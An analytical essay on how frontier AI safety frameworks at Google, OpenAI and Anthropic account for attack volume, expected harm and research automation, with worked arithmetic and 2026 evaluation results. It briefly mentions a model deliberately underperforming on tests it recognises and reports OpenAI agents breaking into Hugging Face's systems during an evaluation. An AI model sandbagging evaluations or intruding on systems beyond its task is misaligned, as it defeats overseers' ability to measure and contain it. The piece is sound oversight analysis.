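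A reference scenario is presumably an account of how an attack might unfold, which Google uses to judge how much a model would help the attacker. Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each risk area but does not describe them in the framework. Harm counts as additional if it goes beyond what would happen without generative AI, a baseline close to OpenAI's "tools of 2021".

### Why expected harm can include quantity

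Expected harm grows with the number of attempts. Suppose attackers make *n* attempts a year, each success does harm *H*, and the model raises the chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁*. The added expected harm is

n × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

A model can also increase the number of attempts, either by attracting new attackers or by doing the work for existing ones. If attackers would make *n₀* attempts without the model and *n₁* with it, the added expected harm is

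(n₁ × p₁ − n₀ × p₀) × H.

Added expected harm can be large even when the model is no more skilled than the attacker. A criminal who could make five attempts a year by hand might have a model make 500, each with the same chance of success. If p is that chance and H is the harm from a successful attempt, the added expected harm is 495 × p × H. "Uplift" is broad enough to cover this, because someone who can launch 500 attempts a year has gained an ability.

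The wording therefore passes the quantity test in principle. If *p* and *H* stay fixed and each success causes new harm, more attempts raise the total expected harm, and enough of them could push it past the threshold. Extra attempts could not change whether a model meets Anthropic's lower weapons threshold or OpenAI's High threshold.

Very different dangers can also have the same expected harm. A thousand incidents that each cost $1 million and a 10% chance of a single $10 billion disaster both come to $1 billion. A threshold based on a single terrible event would cover only the disaster.

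### One attacker or a thousand

To calculate expected harm, someone has to choose *n*, and that choice can decide the result. Take an invented model that helps attackers shut down regional water utilities. It raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 1% to 3%, and each success costs $100 million. Suppose that the company treats $1 billion of added expected harm a year as severe. (Google has published no such figure.)

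If the scenario assumes one attacker who makes one attempt, the model adds 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million, in expected harm, which is 1/500 of the threshold. With a thousand such attackers, it adds $2 billion, twice the threshold. The model reaches the threshold at 500 attackers. It would also reach the threshold if one attacker ran 500 copies of it against 500 different utilities, provided that the attempts were independent and each copy was as likely to succeed as a separate attacker.

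Both assumptions are defensible. A scenario about one group is easier to describe in detail and to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, advises companies to specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. The list doesn't include the number of attackers, although a company could account for it when estimating impact.

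Whether a model reaches the threshold depends as much on how much harm counts as "severe" as on the scenario. If the bar is $2 million, the single attacker would be enough. If it is $100 billion, it would take 50,000 attackers, and there would soon be no water utilities left to attack. Google's glossary does not define "severe", whereas OpenAI gives rough figures for its own bar.

It is also unclear whether the total harm or the harm from each incident has to be severe. "Additional expected harm at severe scale" most naturally refers to the total. If each incident has to be severe, $100 million shutdowns would never meet a $1 billion threshold, however many there were. The cyber CCL is further restricted to uplift with "high impact" attacks. Ten thousand ransomware attacks on dentists and small shops might do billions of dollars of damage in total, but a reader could reasonably conclude that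 none was high impact.

The weapons TCL instead requires a "material risk" of attacks that could do significant harm. If that risk covers all the actors who might use the model, quantity matters here too, because more attempts make at least one such attack more likely. Google does not say how likely an attack must be for the risk to count as material.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's estimates of expected harm as highly uncertain and says the company used them to prioritize scenarios. This is a sensible use of rough numbers, but later testing could still leave out quantity. A company might pick a scenario because many people could attempt it, and then test only whether the model would help one of them.

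### The earlier cyber thresholds

Google DeepMind's first framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was more specific about attackers. It had two cyber thresholds. A model would reach the "enablement" threshold if it could enable "an amateur" to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. It would reach the "autonomy" threshold if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security. Two biological thresholds covered a non-expert who develops known threats and an expert, with a PhD or more, who develops novel ones.

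The amateur threshold has no quantity requirement. A model can meet it by helping one amateur, and Google DeepMind's stated reason for the threshold was that models could help amateurs through the difficult steps of an attack.

The automation threshold comes closer to measuring quantity of work. Its wording doesn't strictly include quantity, since a model that can automate one such attack meets it, no matter how many copies run. But Google DeepMind noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out these attacks. Automation mattered because it would lower the cost and allow attacks "at scale". The attacks required little skill, and automating them would remove the person whose working hours would otherwise limit their number. Extra attempts also help most when attackers are opportunistic and don't care which victim falls.

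Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both the amateur attacker and the requirement of full automation with reductions in the cost of attacks. A model would meet the autonomy threshold if it drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations, for example by fully automating them. A new "uplift" threshold covered significant help with high impact attacks, if that help reduced the overall cost or resources needed by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold.

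A weak model can meet a cost threshold by making many cheap attempts. Suppose a human team spends $5,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, for an average of $10,000 per success. A model succeeds only 1% of the time, but each attempt costs $10, so its average cost per success is $1,000. That is exactly a tenfold reduction, even though the model is fifty times less likely to succeed on any one attempt. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and have no other consequences, such as alerting the victim.

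Even so, the tenfold cut in cost does not strictly pass the quantity test, because doubling the number of attempts doubles both the spending and the expected successes, so the cost per success stays the same. Setup costs could create an exception. Suppose an attack by hand costs $500, while an automated system costs $50,000 to build and $10 per attack to run. One automated attack would cost $50,010, but 10,000 would cost $15 each, so automation would be cheaper only for the large campaign. Google DeepMind did not specify whether such setup costs counted.

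Google DeepMind's reasons for its thresholds did involve quantity. For the uplift threshold, it warned that lower costs could significantly increase the frequency of severe attacks. If money were the only limit, an attacker with a fixed budget could make ten times as many attempts if the cost per attempt fell tenfold. For the autonomy threshold, it mentioned attacks at scale as a consequence of someone stealing the model's weights.

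Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the autonomy threshold and the tenfold figure. It also gave the uplift threshold its present form, replacing lower costs with added expected harm. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to single out the critical threats. Version 3.1 did not change the wording of the cyber CCL but recommended stronger protection for the weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

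| Version | Cyber threshold | What a model has to do | Where quantity appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Enablement | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Nowhere |
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weak targets | In the rationale |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Autonomy | Drastically cut the cost of attacks on weak targets | In the rationale, and in the wording if setup costs count |
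| 2.0, February 2025 | Uplift | Cut the cost of high impact attacks at least tenfold | In the rationale, with the same exception |
| 3.0 and 3.1, since September 2025 | Uplift | Add expected harm at severe scale through high impact attacks | In the wording, if the scenario counts attempts |

The change was useful because the size of a cost reduction doesn't by itself determine how much harm it does. A tenfold cut in the cost of an attack might do little damage if hardly anyone wants to carry it out, while an eightfold cut might do a lot if it is available to 100,000 criminals. Only the tenfold cut would have counted under version 2.0, whereas a calculation of expected harm can rank the two correctly.

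But Google also dropped the only cyber thresholds aimed at poorly defended organizations, which a model of modest skill could harm by attacking many of them. The tenfold figure was also useful to outsiders, who could estimate the cost of an attack with and without the model and debate the result. They can't do the same with expected harm until they know which attacks Google has in mind and how many it assumes. The current rationale for the cyber CCL mentions automated defense and society's ability to adapt, but no longer mentions the scale or frequency of attacks.

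The weapons wording changed in a similar way. Version 2.0 described significant help to "a low-resourced actor" that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause "a mass casualty event". It referred to one actor and one event, so there was nothing to count. Version 3.0 refers to "actors". The plural would not have changed much by itself, but combined with expected harm, it allows the threshold to take the number of actors into account. Google also added medium-resourced actors, so the threshold now covers more people.

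### Manipulation over repeated interactions

Google introduced the manipulation CCL in version 3.0 and still labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, in a way that would reasonably result in severe added harm. The model does the manipulating itself, so computing power limits the number of conversations more than people's working hours do.

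The only reference to duration in the misuse thresholds is the phrase "over the course of interactions with the model". It could describe a model that changes someone's mind slowly, over months of conversation, or one that does so in a single afternoon. It also covers a model that persistently contacts people on its own initiative for weeks, but it doesn't require such persistence, since the person may be the one who restarts the conversation every evening. The phrase matters most for testing, because a test with one conversation per person will underestimate influence that builds up over fifty.

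The wording does not mention the number of people reached, but severe harm usually depends on it. If a model persuades one person in 500 to give up a medical treatment they need, it will have persuaded about one person after 500 conversations and about 100,000 after 50 million conversations with different people. Expected harm includes this difference, provided that Google counts everyone who talks to the model.

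However, a success rate of one in 500 might not count as "systematic", which suggests a reliable effect. "Substantially" suggests a large change in each person. If Google reads both words this way, the number of conversations matters only once a model is fairly good at manipulation. A model that nudged millions of people very slightly could fall short of the threshold even if the combined effect swung an election. If the words refer to the whole population instead, the same model might qualify.

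Google clearly has large-scale manipulation in mind. It defines the area as manipulation that could lead to "large scale harm", and it mentions social defenses against large-scale misuse when explaining why it does not recommend more burdensome security. It also expects this kind of harm to develop relatively slowly, which would give people more time to respond but could also let persistent manipulation do more damage.

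### How Google measured closeness in 2026

In 2026 Google reported that its models were getting close to the cyber CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL itself, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) went further. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the cyber CCL and, for biological information, the weapons CCL. The statement did not include manipulation. "Approaching" is weaker than "reaching", but Google added safeguards in response to the increase in capability.

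Google summarizes these findings more in terms of uplift than expected harm. It refers to a potential for "significant uplift" of people pursuing high-impact cyberattacks, and to "informational uplift with severe harm potential" in biology. These phrases describe how much the model could help and how bad an attack could be, but not the number of attackers or the total harm, although Google may have considered these in its threat models.

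The report spends about five pages on the assessment for the weapons CCL, two on cyberattacks and eleven on manipulation. Independent testers also examined the model in all three areas. For weapons, Google added static evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, and considered whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Underperformance is a particular problem for estimates of expected harm. If the measured *p* is half the true value, the estimated number of successful attacks will also be half the true number, and in a large campaign the estimate could be too low by thousands.

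Later that month, Google published cyber scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model specialized in software engineering and security. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing security flaws* (2026) reports three external evaluations of the model without guardrails. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding vulnerabilities in real software; 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can determine that a vulnerability is exploitable; and 71.0% on a test of fixing flaws.

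These benchmark scores do not establish whether a model has reached the CCL. Scores like these summarize results on separate problems, so they help to estimate *p* but not the number of attempts. Even *p* is uncertain, because a model might score 54.8% by having that chance on every problem, or by always solving 54.8% of the problems and never solving the others. Three independent attempts at each problem would raise the success rate to about 91% in the first case but leave it at 54.8% in the second. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to run each problem several times and report the results for each one.

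According to Help Net Security, Google's teams watched Carbon spend days investigating and fixing bugs in large codebases. This was defensive work, but finding flaws is also useful to an attacker.

Making many attempts would also be cheap. At Carbon's introductory price of $10 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), a thousand attempts of a million tokens each would cost $10,000, plus the cost of the input. A medium-resourced attacker could easily afford that. Google initially limited access to selected cyber defenders, so such an attacker's main obstacle would be getting the model.

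### Vague wording or flexible wording

The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the TCLs an improvement but criticized the framework for relying on Google's internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. Mowshowitz found the Argon report's presentation of the thresholds confusing and often could not tell what a score meant.

He also sees a wider shift toward holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the results as a whole. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He considers the three major companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but notes that none of them is willing to commit to anything.

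There is a good case for the looser wording, though. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind admitted that it was unclear how far its capability levels would translate into real-world harm. A threshold stated in terms of harm addresses that problem directly. It can also cover unforeseen methods of attack, which a threshold about amateurs or costs might miss.

Flexible wording can also account for better defenses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) argues that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, because many cyber capabilities are useful for both attack and defense. If models help utilities fix their software faster, fewer attacks will succeed and expected harm will fall. Under a rule based on the cost of an attempt, the same model would be over the threshold whether or not the utilities' defenses had improved.

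However, a company can count on better defenses before they exist. In the water example, a thousand attackers with a 3% chance of success added $2 billion of expected harm. If the company assumes that better defenses will lower the chance to 1.5%, the added harm falls to $500 million, and the model no longer reaches the threshold. An outsider who sees only the company's conclusion can't tell whether the model is weak or the company is optimistic about the utilities' defenses.

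Secrecy is easiest to defend for biological weapons, where a detailed scenario might give attackers ideas. An attacker would seem to gain much less from knowing how many cyberattacks Google assumes in a year, or how many dollars of damage it considers severe.

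## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, which mention scale

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". No other misuse threshold at the three companies refers so directly to the volume of harmful activity. The number of attacks can count toward Google's cyber threshold, but only through estimates of expected harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is mostly about skill.

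### Removing bottlenecks

OpenAI names two ways a model can remove bottlenecks. It can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, which have decent defenses, or it can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system) that are useful in real operations.

The stated reason also refers to volume. OpenAI worries that such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". The word "existing" matters because OpenAI's High thresholds cover large increases in familiar ways of causing severe harm, so a large increase in ordinary attacks could qualify in principle.

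An invented example shows how the number of copies could matter. A criminal group extorts money from companies in three stages. Each month it can identify 1,000 possible victims, break into 20 companies and negotiate with 60. Its slowest stage limits the total:

completed extortions = min(1,000, 20, 60) = 20.

Suppose one copy of a model can break into two companies a month. With one copy, the group completes 22 extortions a month, and breaking in is still the bottleneck. With twenty copies, the group can break into 60 companies and negotiate with all of them. Further copies would add nothing unless the model could also negotiate. The model is no more skilled, but it has removed the bottleneck. The threshold therefore passes the quantity test, provided "the model" means all the copies an attacker can run.

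It is less clear that OpenAI would count the twenty copies in practice. One automated operation against a reasonably hardened target would be enough to show the first of the two named abilities, so no one would need to measure quantity. The word "including" before the two routes leaves room for others, such as a weak model that attacks thousands of poorly defended companies. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes that reading less likely, because it separates frontier cyber operations, which are sustained campaigns with systemic effects, from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware.

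That distinction is hard to reconcile with the reason for the threshold, because phishing and opportunistic ransomware presumably make up much of the existing attacks whose volume might grow. The extortion group's activity looks a lot like conventional abuse. OpenAI also gives no figure for how much the volume would have to rise, and tripling one gang's output would hardly affect the worldwide balance between attackers and defenders.

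### The Medium level of 2023

OpenAI's first framework, the beta version of December 2023, had four cybersecurity levels. The upper levels mentioned zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps only with tasks such as translation and data analysis | Dropped |
| Medium | Makes operators more productive on key tasks, for example with ">2x time saved" | Dropped |
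| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or carries out such operations from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling, including through the two kinds of automation |
| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits "across all software projects" without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | The same, except that the exploits are for "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

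A model could reach the Medium level by speeding up one operator. Quantity appeared only in the rationale, where OpenAI explained that a model able to replace or accelerate a professional would improve the "quality or quantity of attacks". OpenAI also included less skilled groups that use purchased tools and known methods.

When a model speeds up only part of an operation, the number of attacks also rises by less than the speedup on that part. If an operation takes 100 hours and a model halves the time for 60 of them, the whole operation takes 70 hours. The same staff can then run about 43% more operations, even though they do the assisted tasks twice as fast.

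In version 2, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. That reason is fair, since under the beta OpenAI could still deploy a model whose risk was Medium after safeguards. But dropping Medium also removed the only level that clearly covered a model that makes human attackers more productive without replacing them.

The High level changed in the other direction. In 2023 it focused on scarce, valuable exploits, and OpenAI explicitly excluded weaker abilities to find vulnerabilities because attackers could already buy the results cheaply. Since 2025 the definition has begun with scaling, and the vulnerabilities need only be "operationally relevant".

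The beta described quantity most vividly in its persuasion category, which OpenAI has since removed from the framework. A model as persuasive as typical human writing would have been rated Medium. OpenAI compared its effect to "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", a comparison that matches the worry about expert equivalence almost exactly.

### Attackers who still do some of the work

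*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that the High threshold requires "automating". Models might give human attackers a massive boost before automating anything, which the commentary calls scary. For example, ten hackers who each become five times as productive can do the work of fifty, but if a person still directs every operation, none of them runs by itself from start to finish.

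One reply again relies on the word "including". If skilled labor is the bottleneck, a fivefold increase in productivity may remove it without full automation. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) supports a second reply. It describes High models as ones that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model can assist a person without replacing them, so this description would cover the ten hackers if their operations were sophisticated enough.

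However, the gloss leaves out scale. Someone using it would ask how difficult an intrusion the model can help with, while someone using the framework would ask whether the model lets attackers do more. A model that greatly boosts simple attacks might currently fit neither the gloss nor the two named routes. It would help if OpenAI included both difficulty and scale in the threshold itself.

The commentary expresses fairly little concern about misuse in general, on the grounds that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large-scale, and that a company can withdraw a model it serves from its own computers. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating some delay. It is weaker when attackers can add copies quickly, because little time may pass between the first small incidents and a large campaign. It also fails if someone steals the weights.

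### The first model treated as High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The previous December, it had said that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'". According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

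OpenAI tried to test something related to volume. It had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI wrote that consistency allows an attacker to "scale damage and/or avoid discovery".

An attacker who wants to compromise 90 targets needs about 100 attempts if 90% of them succeed, and ten fail. At a success rate of 10%, the attacker needs about 900 attempts, of which 810 fail, and each failure gives a defender a chance to notice the attack. In the earlier formula for expected harm, N × p × H, consistency means a high p. A high p makes a large number of attempts more dangerous, but it does not measure N, the number of attempts.

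OpenAI used one benchmark for each skill:

- For finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, it used professional-level security puzzles and allowed the model 12 attempts at each. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- For complete operations, it used simulated networks. A model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, compared with 53% for its predecessor.
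- For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a set of vulnerable web applications, and averaged the results of three attempts at each of 34 challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%.

An unreliable model can score well on the second test. If each attempt at a scenario has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 16 independent attempts will succeed about 81% of the time. Allowing repeated attempts makes sense in a dangerous-capability test, since a real attacker can also try again, but the result is little help in estimating how many networks the model could compromise in a week.

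The third test comes closest to measuring volume, but its result was not decisive. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the operational consistency required for High. Yet the models differed by only three percentage points on this test. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, or 102 runs, that is a difference of about three runs, which could easily be chance. The improvement was much clearer on the simulated networks.

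OpenAI acknowledged that the puzzles miss "the capabilities that turn point exploits into scalable, resilient cyber operations". The simulated networks had no active defenders to interrupt an attack. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also ran the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attacks with several stages, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI regarded good results on all three of its own benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for High. It was uncertain whether the model had reached that threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway.

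The tests mainly measured depth (how difficult a task the model can complete) and how reliably it completes easier tasks. They did not measure throughput, the number of successful operations in a given time or for a given cost. A threshold about scaling seems to require that measurement.

### What "many" means at Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened and critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

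"Many" could refer to breadth of skill or to the amount of harm. The sentence's history suggests breadth. In 2023 the threshold required exploits "across all software projects", which describes how broad a model's ability must be. In version 2, OpenAI relaxed "all" to "many" and specified hardened, critical systems. It didn't fully update the rationale, which still refers to exploits for "all software".

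The number of systems a model can break is also a poor guide to the number of victims. A flaw in one popular operating system can expose hundreds of millions of computers, while flaws in thirty specialized industrial programs might expose a few hundred sites. One of the catastrophic scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "wormable" exploit against a widely deployed system. Such an exploit spreads from machine to machine by itself, so a single success could do enormous damage. Read strictly, the first route would not cover a model that could do this to only one system.

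More attempts can still help a model meet the threshold by increasing the number of systems it breaks. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking each of 100 hardened systems on any attempt. If it tries each system once, it will break about five. If it makes 60 independent attempts at each, it will break about 95, which most people would call many. If instead it can always break the same five systems and never the other 95, extra attempts make no difference. OpenAI does not say how many attempts an evaluator should allow, how long they may take or how much they may cost.

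The second route has even less to do with volume. It requires a novel strategy because OpenAI considers novel operations unpredictable and scarce. A million copies of a model using only known methods would not meet it, which is consistent with OpenAI's general definition of Critical. But the phrases "without human intervention" and "given only a high level desired goal" describe models whose volume of work is not limited by human working hours.

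### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical. It based the warning on several days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the threshold in plainer language as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance.

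In its announcement, OpenAI relies on a public benchmark called ExploitBench, a fresh set of browser vulnerabilities, and assessments by its own experts. The system card adds several other tests, including Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and an internal test called Sandbox Bench.

| Test | What Astra had to attack | Result | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
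| ExploitBench | 41 known vulnerabilities in one browser component | 100% | Depth |
| Fresh set | 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the same component | Far more successful exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens | Depth |
| Expert-led assessments | One browser and one operating system | Working exploits for both | Depth and persistence |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets of three kinds | 10 solved, compared with 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Breadth |
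| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges | 86 solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Breadth |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative than it looks. All 41 vulnerabilities are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra had five attempts at each and got full credit if any attempt fully succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 56% of its attempts at each vulnerability has about an even chance of a perfect score. OpenAI adds that the score may be inflated because Astra had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one case, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given and fell back on another it remembered.

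OpenAI built the fresh set to deal with this problem, using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on this set too, and found two zero-days that OpenAI had not planted. These results are much better evidence of real ability, but they come from one component of one browser.

The expert-led assessments are the most relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's staff supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours. OpenAI says there were several such evaluations but describes only these two, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

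For these assessments, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies that work on parts of the task. The Critical determination therefore already depends in part on parallelism, although the threshold does not mention it. If a single agent had failed on the same targets, using more copies would have changed the evidence for the determination without any change to the model's weights. The system card gives no single-agent result for comparison. OpenAI was right to test Astra this way, since an attacker could also run many copies, but it makes the limits of the threshold less clear. A model that needs 64 copies and two days would apparently count, but the wording does not settle whether one that needs 64,000 copies and a year would as well.

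The evidence for breadth is mixed. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, and its successes included zero-days in systems as varied as browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra left most of the challenges rated Medium or Hard unsolved and solved none of the Elite challenges, the most difficult group. OpenAI's experts did show Astra defeating hardened software, but only in the two cases they describe.

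The threshold requires both "many" and "hardened", and none of these tests shows the two together very convincingly. OpenAI had to infer that Astra could break many hardened systems from its deep successes against a few of them and its broader successes against less protected ones. The inference is plausible, and if it is wrong, the result is mostly inconvenience for OpenAI and its customers. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have used the same results to argue that "many" had not yet been shown.

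Little of the evidence concerns throughput. OpenAI reported that Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could then expect roughly three times as many successes, as long as similar targets did not run out. This would have been especially relevant to the High threshold, but it has no bearing on the wording of the Critical threshold.

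Astra also solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none seven months earlier. The benchmark may have changed since then, but there is a clear improvement in long attacks, where persistence matters most.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold to compare with OpenAI's. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed further investigation. It described them as the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but Anthropic never turned this description into a threshold. "Enhance" would have covered attackers who still do some of the work.

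One likely explanation for the lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's RSP is that most cyberattacks fall well short of the company's high bar for catastrophic risk. But OpenAI also sets a high bar, and it still found cyber scenarios that would reach it. Anthropic does cover cyber offense in the compliance framework it published for California's SB 53 in December 2025, and it said it uses tiers to evaluate models' capabilities in each area the framework covers. Someone comparing the companies' cyber thresholds would therefore have to look beyond the RSP.

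### Why OpenAI is rewriting the framework

In the April 2025 text, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, between the two announcements about Astra, the company said that it would change the framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company wanted a new framework. Some of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and early results suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI then concluded that developing and testing powerful models internally was becoming riskier. It wanted a framework that combines monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and that better reflects future models and the environments they work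 in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the existing framework dates to 2023 and that models are now approaching or reaching the thresholds it describes. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

These reasons are mainly about when safeguards should apply. None of them mentions the volume of attacks, the meaning of "many" or the automation requirement, although a rewrite could address all three.

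OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August under stricter requirements. On 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks should be required before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

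Until OpenAI finishes the rewrite, its cyber thresholds cannot distinguish Astra from a more capable model. Critical is the highest level, so a successor that finds ten times as many vulnerabilities, or finds them at a hundredth of the cost, would receive the same designation.

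## Thresholds for automated AI research, which count teams, costs and speed

Speed and cost are central to all three companies' thresholds for automated AI research, though they play no part in OpenAI's cyber thresholds. The automated research thresholds cover AI systems that help to build better AI systems. If the better systems speed up the work again, the result is recursive self-improvement, and dangerous capabilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Because the concern is how fast AI improves, the companies wrote these thresholds in terms of rates, and they compare their models with whole teams as well as with individual researchers.

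### The wording in force

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. The threshold also covers other fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

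Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for acceleration and another for automation. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement either by skill or by speed.

| Threshold | What the model has to do | Cost or speed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Replace the entire research staff | Up to five times the human cost | The current staff |
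| Anthropic, acceleration | Help to speed up AI progress | Twice as fast | Progress without significant help from AI |
| Google, acceleration | Help to speed up AI progress | Substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | Do the work of any Google team that works on improving AI | Comparable total cost | That team's cost |
| OpenAI, High | Have the impact of giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | None | The same researchers in 2024 |
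| OpenAI, Critical, by skill | Be a superhuman research scientist | None | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, by speed | Produce a new generation of model | A fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

Most of these thresholds pass the quantity test. If each copy of a model can do a tenth of an average researcher's work, one copy can't replace a researcher, but ten thousand might replace a staff of a thousand, provided that their contributions add up. The clearest exception is OpenAI's criterion of a superhuman research scientist, which tests only for expert equivalence. A million merely competent agents would not meet it, although they could still reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by making research five times as fast.

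OpenAI's High threshold describes the skill of one assistant but measures impact. Three weaker assistants per researcher might have the same impact, so the number of copies can matter. The threshold also refers to "every" researcher, so a model so expensive that only fifty researchers could use it would presumably fall short. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises concerns about the cyber threshold but accepts this one, and says models below it aren't scary.

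Google's "any team" is ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model could reach the level by automating the team with the most routine work. It could also mean that the model must be able to replace every team, which is close to Anthropic's "entire set".

### Paying for skill with copies

The cost limits determine how far extra copies can make up for a model's lack of skill. For example, a company might employ 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, or $1 billion in total, and pay $100,000 a year to run one copy of its model. The weaker the model is, the more copies it takes to do one researcher's work.

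| Copies needed per researcher | Yearly cost of replacing the staff | Within Anthropic's cost limit? | Within Google's cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | $4 billion | Yes | No |
| 60 | $6 billion | No | No |

A model that costs four times as much as the people it replaces therefore meets Anthropic's condition but not Google's, unless Google interprets "comparable" cost very loosely. Google's level could still be easier to reach overall if automating a single team is enough.

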